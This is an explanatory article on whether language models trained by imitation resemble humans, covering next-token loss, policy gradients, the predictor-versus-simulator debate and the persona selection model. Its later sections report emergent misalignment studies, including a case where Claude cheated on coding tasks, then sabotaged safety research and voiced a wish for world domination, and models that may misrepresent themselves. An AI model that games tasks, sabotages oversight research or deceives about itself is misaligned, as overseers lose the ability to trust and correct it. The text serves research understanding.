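# Whether models trained to imitate humans come to resemble them, and when reinforcement learning makes imitation unnecessary

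## Learning by imitation and learning by reward

A machine-learning system that acts, whether by writing text, playing chess or steering a car, can learn its behaviour in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, it learns to reproduce or predict records of what demonstrators, mostly people, did. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the actions that earn more reward become more likely. Both methods produce a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation and is now usually a neural network.

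Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by both methods. They first learn to predict an enormous amount of mostly human writing. Developers then reward them for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Game-playing programs and robots have combined the methods in other proportions, and some have learned without any human examples. The proportions matter because imitation trains a system to do what people do, while a reward for results doesn't depend on whether the system reached them as a person would.

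### The next-token loss

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some preceding text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens which really came next receive higher probability. The data are web pages, books, code and other documents, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more according to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Training drives down the *next-token loss*, the average over all $N$ tokens of

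$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ for the text before it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual token a probability of one half pays 0.69 for it, and a model that gave it one in a hundred pays 4.6.

Suppose that in the training text a certain sentence about a hot drink continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that assigns these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, while one that assigns 50% to each word has a loss of 0.69. A model that assigns 99% to "tea" and 1% to "coffee" has a loss of 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever the next word is "coffee". The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

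This holds in general. Write $p$ for the distribution of human text and $q$ for the model's. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) sets out, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; H(p) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The *entropy* $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and it does not depend on the model. The *KL divergence* measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the divergence from human text to model. In this direction, the divergence grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to something people do write, so the model has to assign some probability to typing errors, bad arguments and rare opinions.

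Two qualifications apply from the start. The target is the distribution of the training text, and that differs from the distribution of human behaviour: the corpus contains fiction and machine-generated data, and most of what people do never gets written down. Moreover, nearly every long passage occurs only once. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), or *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026)

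 shows that a network able to represent any function would reach the lowest loss by outputting exactly the frequencies found in its training data. For a passage that occurs once, that would mean certainty about the one token that followed. What a real model predicts for new text depends on how it generalises, and the loss alone does not settle that.

Comparing the uncertainty in a model's predictions with its loss gives a partial check on whether the model comes close to matching its data, since the two would be equal if its probabilities matched the data. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compared them in OLMo 2, a family of openly published language models, and found them equal on the data each model had last trained on. After further training on selected answers, they were no longer equal on the original pretraining text. Equality is necessary for a match with human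 text but does not prove one, because predictions can have the right amount of uncertainty and still favor the wrong words.

### From prediction to imitation

Predicting means assigning probabilities to outcomes, and imitating also requires acting on samples from those probabilities. A weather forecaster can't make it rain by predicting rain, but a model that predicts text can easily be used to write it. A few lines of code draw a token from the predicted distribution, append it to the text and repeat.

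The same predictions can produce different text, depending on how the code chooses tokens. If it draws them in proportion to their probabilities, the model in the example above writes "tea" 70% of the time, as people do. If it always takes the most likely token, the model writes "tea" every time. A setting called *temperature* allows results in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the model writes "tea" about 84% of the time. So a model can predict people well and still behave with less variety than they do. Whether a good predictor must resemble what it predicts is a separate question, and it is disputed.

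People can't turn a prediction directly into an action. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that a person who predicts another's next word is predicting a sound, whereas saying the word takes motor commands to the mouth and larynx. People copy others when something makes them want to, and they often decline to copy those they despise. A pretrained model doesn't need a desire to imitate, because it outputs its predictions directly.

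### The RL objective and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning replaces the record of what people did with a score. If $\tau$ is one complete attempt at a task, $R(\tau)$ its total reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, training seeks the weights that maximise expected total reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the attempts it learns from, so every change to the policy also changes its later training data. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is usually a single number for the whole answer.

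The usual way to raise $J$ is a *policy-gradient* method. The policy makes an attempt and something scores it. The algorithm works out which small change in the weights would have made the chosen actions more probable, and moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the score:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

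Here $a_t$ is the action taken in situation $s_t$. The reward enters only as a number, so the algorithm requires no information about how the scorer works. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains that the same method therefore works for a simulator, a physical robot or a rule that checks answers.

Its weakness is that its updates are noisy. When an attempt ends well, every action in it gets credit, including the useless ones, and this averages out only over many attempts. Most versions subtract a *baseline* from the reward, such as the average reward of recent attempts, so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. Such a baseline reduces the noise without changing the expected update.

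### A two-move puzzle

In a simple puzzle, for example, a player starts with 2 and must reach 9 in exactly two moves. The allowed moves are "add 1", "add 3" and "multiply by 3". Two of the nine possible sequences succeed: add 1 and then multiply by 3, or multiply by 3 and then add 3.

An imitation learner is trained on records of people playing. Suppose that of 100 people, 70 used the solution that begins with adding 1, 10 used the other solution, and 20 made the mistake of adding 3 and then multiplying, which gives 15. A learner that minimises the loss plays these three sequences in the same proportions, so it solves the puzzle 80% of the time and makes the mistake 20% of the time.

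A reinforcement learner receives the rules and a reward of 1 for reaching 9, but no records. If it begins by choosing moves at random, it succeeds on average in two of every nine attempts. Suppose it first succeeds by multiplying by 3 and then adding 3. If its policy keeps a separate score for each move in each position, an update with a step size of one raises the probability of each of those moves from 33% to 58%, and that of the whole sequence from 11% to 33%. With enough training, the learner solves the puzzle nearly every time. Both solutions earn full reward, so which one it settles on depends on its early luck.

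A human demonstration of the same two moves would have produced the same update. More generally, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that imitation is a special case of the policy gradient in which the attempts come from a fixed dataset and every demonstrated action counts as a success. The methods differ in who produced the moves and whether anything checked them, so the imitation learner picks up the 20 failures along with the successes.

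Reinforcement learning can also start from the imitation learner's policy. Training then gradually removes the mistake, and the player will probably settle on the popular human solution, which starts out seven times as common as the alternative. The resulting player is then better than the people it learned from but still plays in their style.

Chance was enough to find a solution here because the puzzle is small. If it took twenty moves and had only one winning sequence, a random player would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts, and until it succeeded there would be nothing to reinforce. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, draw the same conclusion for language models: if neither the model nor its engineers can produce correct answers, training on correct answers cannot progress. They also show that several popular RL algorithms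 for right-or-wrong tasks all increase the probability of a correct answer, but on different scales. At the optimum that probability is one, and the reward does not depend on how the model divides it among several correct answers. Any human-like preference among those answers therefore has to come from something other than the reward.

### The usual order of training

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush and then mentions the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, answers in a complete sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

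All training after pretraining is called *post-training*, and it usually begins with more imitation. In *supervised fine-tuning*, or instruction tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model on the same next-token loss, now computed only over the answers. This narrows what the model imitates from everything in the corpus to the kind of reply the developers want.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People, or increasingly other AI models, compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the language model and its version before this stage limits how far it drifts. Human judgement still shapes the result, but the model now learns what people approve of, which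 can differ from what they would have written.

The newest of these stages is *RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code. People choose the tasks and write the checks, but no one needs to demonstrate or judge a solution. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many developers of reasoning models have switched off the KL penalty at this stage, which removes an explicit constraint on how far the model can move from the imitation-trained one. Laboratories order the stages differently, and some repeat or merge them, but Lambert describes a trend towards more computation at every stage, with a growing share going to RLVR. By 2026 the training had extended to agents that use tools over many steps.

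### Four kinds of resemblance

"Human-like" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. *Behavioural resemblance* means producing similar outputs, with the same answers, errors and spread of choices. *Representational resemblance* means having similar internal concepts, as when a network's internal states group and separate things much as people do. *Computational resemblance* means going through similar processing steps from input to output. *Motivational resemblance* means being driven to act by similar things.

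A system can resemble humans in one of these ways without resembling them in the others. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as a careful clerk but adds in binary circuits, so on that task it resembles the clerk in behaviour but not in computation. An image classifier might group spaniels with terriers and keep both far from lorries, as a person would, yet do nothing with the picture except print a label. A recorded voice that apologises for keeping callers waiting behaves like a sorry person but has no motives. Byrnes expects that future AI could use the human brain's learning algorithms without human drives, which would be computational resemblance without motivational resemblance.

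Language models are a harder case than the recording. According to Byrnes, a pretrained model has no desire to imitate people, but it acquires human-like desires and habits along with the behaviour it imitates, because they underlie that behaviour in people. Its behaviour in familiar situations can't show whether it has acquired such motives, since it would produce the same words there if it had copied only people's phrases.

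### What would answer the two questions

Models trained to imitate humans may resemble them in behaviour, in concepts and processing, or in motives, and each kind of resemblance needs its own comparison with humans. For behaviour, researchers can give people and models the same new tasks and check whether a model differs from people more than people differ from one another. For concepts and processing, they have to compare a network's internal states with human similarity judgements or brain recordings, or change those states and observe the effects. To test motives, they need situations where different motives would lead to different actions. A control, such as an untrained network or one trained without human data, is useful in all these tests because some resemblance may come from the task itself. For example, any system that adds correctly will give the same answers as a person who adds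 correctly.

Whether reinforcement learning makes imitation unnecessary depends on the task. The cleanest test is to fix a task and a level of performance, remove the human demonstrations, and see whether *RL from scratch*, which starts from random weights, reaches that level with a practical amount of computation. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human games, is the best-known success. When RL from scratch fails, a weaker test is whether the model needs human data only to start learning or continues to benefit from it later.

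For language models, the answer is in dispute. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that only two explanations of competent action work in practice, imitating people and searching for actions that bring about a desired result. Byrnes attributes language models' abilities almost entirely to imitation. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of their training, so older evidence for this view may not hold for long. The dispute depends on how much a model can do after reinforcement learning that its base model could not do even with many attempts, which can be measured.

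Whether a model needs imitation to become capable is also a separate question from whether it needs imitation to resemble humans. A model might have nothing more to learn about mathematics from human text and still reason in human phrases, because its training began with imitating that text. To find out whether the resemblance lasts, researchers have to compare the same model with humans before and after reinforcement learning, using the same measure.

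## What a model must learn in order to predict human text

A language model begins to resemble people during pretraining, when it learns only to predict what they wrote. Most passages don't come with a description of their author, so the model has to infer what it can about the author to predict the next word.

### Working out who is writing

Suppose a corpus contains unsigned text by two authors in equal amounts. Where the word "the" belongs, the careless author types "teh" 10% of the time and the careful one 0.1% of the time. At the start of a new passage, the best estimate for "teh" at such a place is the average, 5.05%. Then a "teh" appears. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the careless author is writing becomes

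$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 0.99$$

The estimated probability of another "teh" nearly doubles, to 9.9%. Predictions about everything else the two authors do differently change too. If the careless author ends 20% of messages with "lol" and the careful one 1%, the probability of a closing "lol" rises from 10.5% to 19.8%, although no "lol" has appeared yet. A correct spelling is much weaker evidence, and it would take about 44 in a row to make the two authors equally likely again.

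A predictor that gave "teh" a probability of 5.05% regardless of author would have an average loss of 0.200 on this choice, and one that took the author into account would have 0.166. Training therefore pushes a network towards telling the authors apart. It can do this without author labels by continuing passages that contain a "teh" differently from passages that don't.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only if its probabilities are right at every position, given all the preceding text. The paper counts two passages as equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after either one. An ideal predictor must distinguish passages that are not equivalent, and it can ignore every other difference. It therefore needs exactly the information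 about the writer that affects the text.

Real networks can come close to this ideal on simple data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the first on tosses of coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the second on tosses of coins of every possible bias. Both then predicted 256 tosses of a 20% or 80% coin. The first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit advantage that exact Bayesian calculation gives.

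Human authors also write differently enough to affect how well a model predicts their text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the books of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others.

The evidence is less clear on what large models infer about the people behind a text. It is fairly good for one trait, skill at chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a simple classifier could tell weak players from strong ones using the internal states of a model trained on game records, and was much more accurate than when it used an untrained network. The evidence is weaker for chatbot users. Researchers had reported reading a user's age, gender, education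 and social status from a model's internal states with accuracies above 90%, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that counts of words and letter combinations did almost as well without any language model. The model may still represent its users, but those accuracies can't establish that it does. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, was asked to infer such traits from conversations and mostly did no better than always guessing the most common group.

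Some of the mistakes models make are ones a good Bayesian predictor would also make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six frontier models misjudging authors' ages when the text goes against age stereotypes. Formal writing usually comes from older people, so a predictor that has learned this will overestimate the age of a seventeen-year-old who writes formally.

### Yudkowsky's argument

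A model of the writer might seem to make the network similar to the writer. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that it does not. Yudkowsky is an AI safety researcher, and GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models. The argument has three steps:

1. Much text records the results of processes that are harder to predict than the text is to write.
2. Learning to predict such text is therefore a harder task than being a human.
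3. Because the task is both different and harder, it would be surprising if a network that learned it ended up thinking the way humans do.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". A person writes a line by picking two primes and multiplying them, whereas a model has to factor 8633 to predict the rest of the line. With very large primes, multiplying is still easy, but factoring is so hard that encryption systems have relied on that difficulty. Similarly, a model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to work out what happened in the laboratory, which the scientists only had to report. A model also has to know which mistake a particular person will make, even though the person makes it without trying.

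*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why prediction can be harder than generation even for very simple data. Take a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. To generate the sequence, it only has to keep track of which of the three steps comes next. A reader predicting the sequence has to do more, even if they know exactly how the machine works. If they start at a random point and see a 1, it could be the fixed 1 (probability two thirds) or a random one (one third), and they have to track both possibilities until later symbols rule one out. Small transformers trained on processes of this type learn to do this, and their internal states encode the probabilities.

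Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the list gave the primes before the product, a predictor would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, replying to Yudkowsky, noted that texts often describe an outcome before the events that produced it.

### Whether the task is harder than being a human

The second step is less secure. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a predictor could become much smarter than people, but doubted that we can learn much about a predictor from the difficulty of its task. He compared prediction to a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A player who can't break it guesses and wins a third of the time. The difficulty of perfect play doesn't help explain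 how this player plays. Language models are in a similar position, because none is close to perfect prediction.

Jan Kulveit objected that humans face an unlimited prediction task too. Brains predict their sensory input, among other things, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that can be observed. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same comparison through predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. If humans do face such a task, then facing one doesn't rule out human-like thought.

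In the discussion, Yudkowsky made the narrower claim that being human is not enough to solve the task GPTs are trained on. That is true, and it corrects the common belief that a model trained on human text cannot exceed human ability. But it doesn't support the third step. A later reviewer accused *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* of defending the modest claim that the training task is prediction while advancing the bold claim that the resulting models are not imitators. The reviewer also pointed out that whether a network thinks differently from people should depend much more on whether its task is different than on whether it is harder.

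### Sharing machinery with the writer

Kulveit replies mainly to the third step, arguing that a real network has limited size and computation and so has to use them where they reduce the loss most. Kulveit divides human errors into random ones, which are hardly worth trying to predict, and systematic ones, which a network can often predict most simply by emulating the process that produces them.

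For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will write that 52 − 17 = 45. A model could memorise many of this pupil's answers, but learning the faulty procedure would take far less capacity. The model also needs the correct procedure, because other writers use it, and some way of telling which one applies. As a whole, the model is quite unlike the pupil, but one part of it subtracts just as the pupil does. A model that predicts many different people can therefore still have human-like parts, and if people have a lot in common, a limited network can save capacity by learning the common parts once.

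Yudkowsky anticipates something like this in his post. He argues that a person who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't do it with one process that behaves like a handaxe and a smaller one that works out which handaxe to be. Christiano agreed that working out whom to simulate and then simulating them is probably a bad description of what GPTs do. The comparison with flint is still weak, because a brain can't chip, whereas a network predicting the answer to a subtraction problem can do the subtraction itself.

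An experiment by Feder and Urbanke shows that the training objective alone does not determine what a network learns. They generated sequences built from 16 symbols, each of which stood for a hidden pair of independent components, with a new code for every sequence. They measured how much worse each predictor did than one that knew the source exactly. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal Bayesian predictor was 0.038 bits per token worse, and one that ignored the hidden pairs was 0.124 bits worse. Two-layer transformers were 0.134 and 0.143 bits worse in two runs, so they had largely missed the structure. Eight-layer transformers with the same objective but more training came within about 0.003 bits of the ideal Bayesian predictor. The experiment involves no human writers, so it can't show that a limited network will learn a human-like solution.

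Christiano also distinguished between a model that might think *in order to* predict what a person would write and one that might do its useful thinking *via* predicting what a person would write. In the second case, the model has learned to produce the steps people take when they reason, and those steps lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people there. Christiano expected the first kind to dominate in the limit of very strong predictors, but regarded the question as empirical for models well short of that limit.

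### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar, each as an individual. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, so anyone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn to keep her sober. They argue that she would also stay sober if she acted out what she predicted, and that a language model that writes angrily likewise need not be angry.

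Human actors can draw on their own anger to play an angry character, and people often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works because all human brains have the same basic structure, so each can serve as a template for the others. A language model starts training without such a template. They also point out that reasoning well about an uncertain event usually means tracking several possibilities at once rather than playing through one in detail.

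The argument is convincing for states like drunkenness, which affect everything a person does and would interfere with predicting sober people. It doesn't apply to every trait. An actress who plays an accountant and must produce correct accounts for new figures has to actually do the arithmetic. It is unclear whether the argument applies to motives. An actress can play a kind person without being kind, but a limited network that must predict kindness in thousands of unfamiliar situations might learn to do so either by some detached calculation or by using something that works much as kindness does in people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the actress may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, and they don't claim that no machine could have anything like a human mental state. They claim that it takes further argument to conclude that the actress resembles her role.

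### Simulators and role-players

On another view, the characters in the generated text have the human-like properties, and the network does not. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this view partly from the work of janus, a pseudonymous writer who described language models as *simulators* in 2022. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that samples its predictions, and the characters are its *simulacra*. A simulacrum can seem to have beliefs and goals, but on this account the simulator has none.

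According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model is more like an improviser than an actor with a script. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and the model maintains a distribution over them that narrows as the conversation continues. The spelling example shows how chance can narrow it. A model that generates text as one of the two authors starts with even odds. If it happens to sample a "teh", that word becomes part of the context, and from then on the model will write as the careless author with 99% probability, even though nobody chose that character.

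Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of commitment with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model asked to think of an object without naming it generates each answer to fit the previous ones. If the guesser gives up and the model names an object, regenerating that reply will sometimes produce a different object that also fits all the answers.

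Yudkowsky's post ends by denying that GPTs are simulators, but this is partly a dispute about words. A network that outputs probabilities is a predictor, and the same network in a sampling loop simulates whatever it predicts. The substantive disagreement is about what lies behind the characters it simulates. Yudkowsky and Soares think a human-like mask covers something unknown and not very human-like. Shanahan and colleagues say a base model has no true voice and no agenda of its own, so it is "role-play all the way down". They take no position on whether the network represents its characters explicitly. Both descriptions apply most directly to base models. The persona selection model, which developed later from the role-play view, concerns how further training favors one character.

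### How an observation becomes a behaviour

Byrnes thinks prediction makes language models more human-like than Yudkowsky allows. He argues that pretraining turns an observation directly into a behaviour, whereas people copy others only when they want to. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of someone watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing is possible and leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream or want to fit in with Ahmed. Byrnes thinks the wish to copy always originates in the brain's own reward signals.

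Byrnes thinks this difference matters for safety. A person without social instincts could understand other people very well and use that knowledge only to manipulate them. A pretrained model has no purpose before it starts imitating, so it doesn't learn about human behaviour to serve a separate purpose. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes concludes that models which get their abilities by imitation are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate are not. He explicitly rejects Yudkowsky's predictor argument as a reason to think otherwise.

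Base models turn observations of human text into behaviour, but this does not settle how far they resemble humans. Yudkowsky and Soares's actress would do the same if told to act out her predictions. Byrnes acknowledges that a model may not generalise as a person would, and cites jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

### What experiments could check

The pupil's subtraction suggests a test of the actress argument. Suppose a model continues the pupil's homework and writes 45. If it predicts the mistake as an outside expert would, its internal states may also contain the correct answer, 35. If it only runs the faulty procedure, 35 should be missing, and disabling the parts that run it should worsen the model's predictions for every writer who uses that procedure. Chess allows a similar comparison because strong moves are known. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses probes and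 interventions to study how Maia-2, a chess model trained on human games, simulates players of different strengths. A model that represents the strong move while predicting a weak one would resemble the actress, at least in chess.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano proposes a test of whether useful thinking happens via the prediction of human thought. A model predicts the outcome of a news story once directly and once by first predicting a person who reasons about it step by step. If the second way gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. The test should now use base models, since reinforcement learning trains many newer models to write whatever steps lead to correct answers, whether or not people would take them.

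The role-play view predicts that the object a model reveals at the end of twenty questions will change when its last reply is generated again. This prediction applies only if the replies are sampled, because a model that always takes the most likely token will name the same object every time. The model must also have nowhere to write the object down in secret. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a hidden monologue would let the model commit to an object, and many current models reason at length before they answer.

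It is harder to test whether there is something behind the characters. One could have a base model play many different characters in the same unfamiliar situations. If its choices always follow the character, that favours the view that the model is only role-playing. A tendency that appears in every character, and that neither the training text nor the situation explains, would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

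Suppose researchers add to the training data many first-person accounts by members of an invented, widely despised group who all have an unusual habit. A person who read them and shared the contempt would become less likely to take up the habit. If Byrnes is right, a base model asked to continue such an account should reproduce the habit as readily as if everyone admired the group.

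## How further training turns a text predictor into one human-like character

A base model can continue text as almost any character, but people who use a chatbot nearly always meet the same one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that builds on the role-play view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many *personas*: real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. The name refers to the character in the dialogue, not to the network that generates its text.

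Even a base model can play this character. A developer gives it a document formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model continues the assistant's part. An early version of this method put fourteen examples of helpful conversations before the user's question. The examples make a helpful reply the most probable continuation without changing the network's weights. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training has a similar effect but makes it permanent, so the Assistant's traits still explain most of what the system does. The philosophy paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) accordingly calls the Assistant a "privileged persona" rather than one passing role among many.

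### How a training example changes the character

Suppose the training data includes a reply to a coding request that contains a security hole the user didn't ask for. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply, and they predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like such characters in other ways.

The calculation is the same as for the careless speller. Say the model's initial expectation is that the Assistant is 90% likely to be a competent and well-meaning programmer, 9% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious. These characters add an unrequested security hole to 1%, 20% and 60% of their replies. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities:

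| Character | At first | After one insecure reply | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 27% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 55% | 49% |
| Malicious | 1% | 18% | 49% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often. The reply would then be no evidence about which character wrote it, so the probabilities would stay the same.

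A weakness of the theory is that it could also have explained a different result. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who don't know better, so if training on it had only made models sloppy, that could have counted as a success too. But the theory does predict that malicious answers become more common than before, as they do in the table, even though careless programmers start out nine times as common as malicious ones.

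Training only roughly follows Bayes' rule. After thousands of replies containing insecure code, the rule would leave almost no doubt about the character, but models trained on such data give harmful answers only some of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat further training as only an update on evidence.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the theory is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models on replies that contained insecure code. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct did so most often. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code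 that the prompt presented as educational.

The educational version is the more informative control, because the model still learned to write insecure code and only the apparent reason for it changed. Developers can change the apparent reason on purpose, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion piece, describes a case in which Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Claude did not express that desire when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

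The effect extends beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write right and wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while right answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

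Wang and colleagues got the same result by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. This is stronger evidence that the malicious character already existed in the model, because a reward is a single number, with no malicious text to copy. A character such as a "bad boy" also appeared in some of the models' written reasoning.

A model trained on harmful data can give harmful answers and still identify with an aligned AI. If training simply selected a malicious character, that character should appear in everything the model does. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B models on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each model whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned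 AI in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet over ten attempts per question, the insecure code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the security model to 97% and the legal model to 92%.

The result doesn't rule out a malicious character, because such a character might lie about itself. But the theory doesn't explain why training on bad financial advice should produce a malicious character that is honest about itself, while training on bad legal advice produces one that lies. A preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues suggests that training may be able to change a model's harmful behaviour without changing its self-assessment, or the reverse. In every model they analysed, the internal pattern linked to harmful behaviour was almost unrelated to the pattern linked to self-assessment.

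*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. When models trained on harmful data answered questionnaires in assigned roles, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more. We wouldn't expect these changes if training had simply switched the model from a good character to a bad one, although the paper presents the damage as only one aspect of emergent misalignment.

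### Character traits inside the network

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can look for a *direction*, a pattern of changes across those numbers, that correlates with a trait. They can then test whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called *steering*.

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after harmful training and steered GPT-4o with each. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is active in ordinary documents on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically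 evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove almost all misaligned answers from a model that had become misaligned through insecure code, as one would expect if the original character was still available.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. By steering single features, they made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They also asked whether human-written text could cause emergent misalignment, and found that text on the relevant subjects was not enough. The structure of the replies, or phrasing typical of language models, was also important. The content of the training data therefore doesn't by itself determine which character the model adopts.

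*Persona vectors* offer a simpler way to find a trait that researchers can already name. They prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and keep the answers that succeed. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues used this method to find out when such directions form (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so they described a person named Alex who had the trait and let the model continue a story about him, for instance after Alex finds a neighbour's lost wallet.

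The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from the base model also steered the fully post-trained version, so post-training kept these directions rather than building new ones. This supports the claim that the Assistant draws on traits learned from human text. It doesn't show that the model stores whole characters, because the method isolates one trait at a time.

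### The Assistant axis

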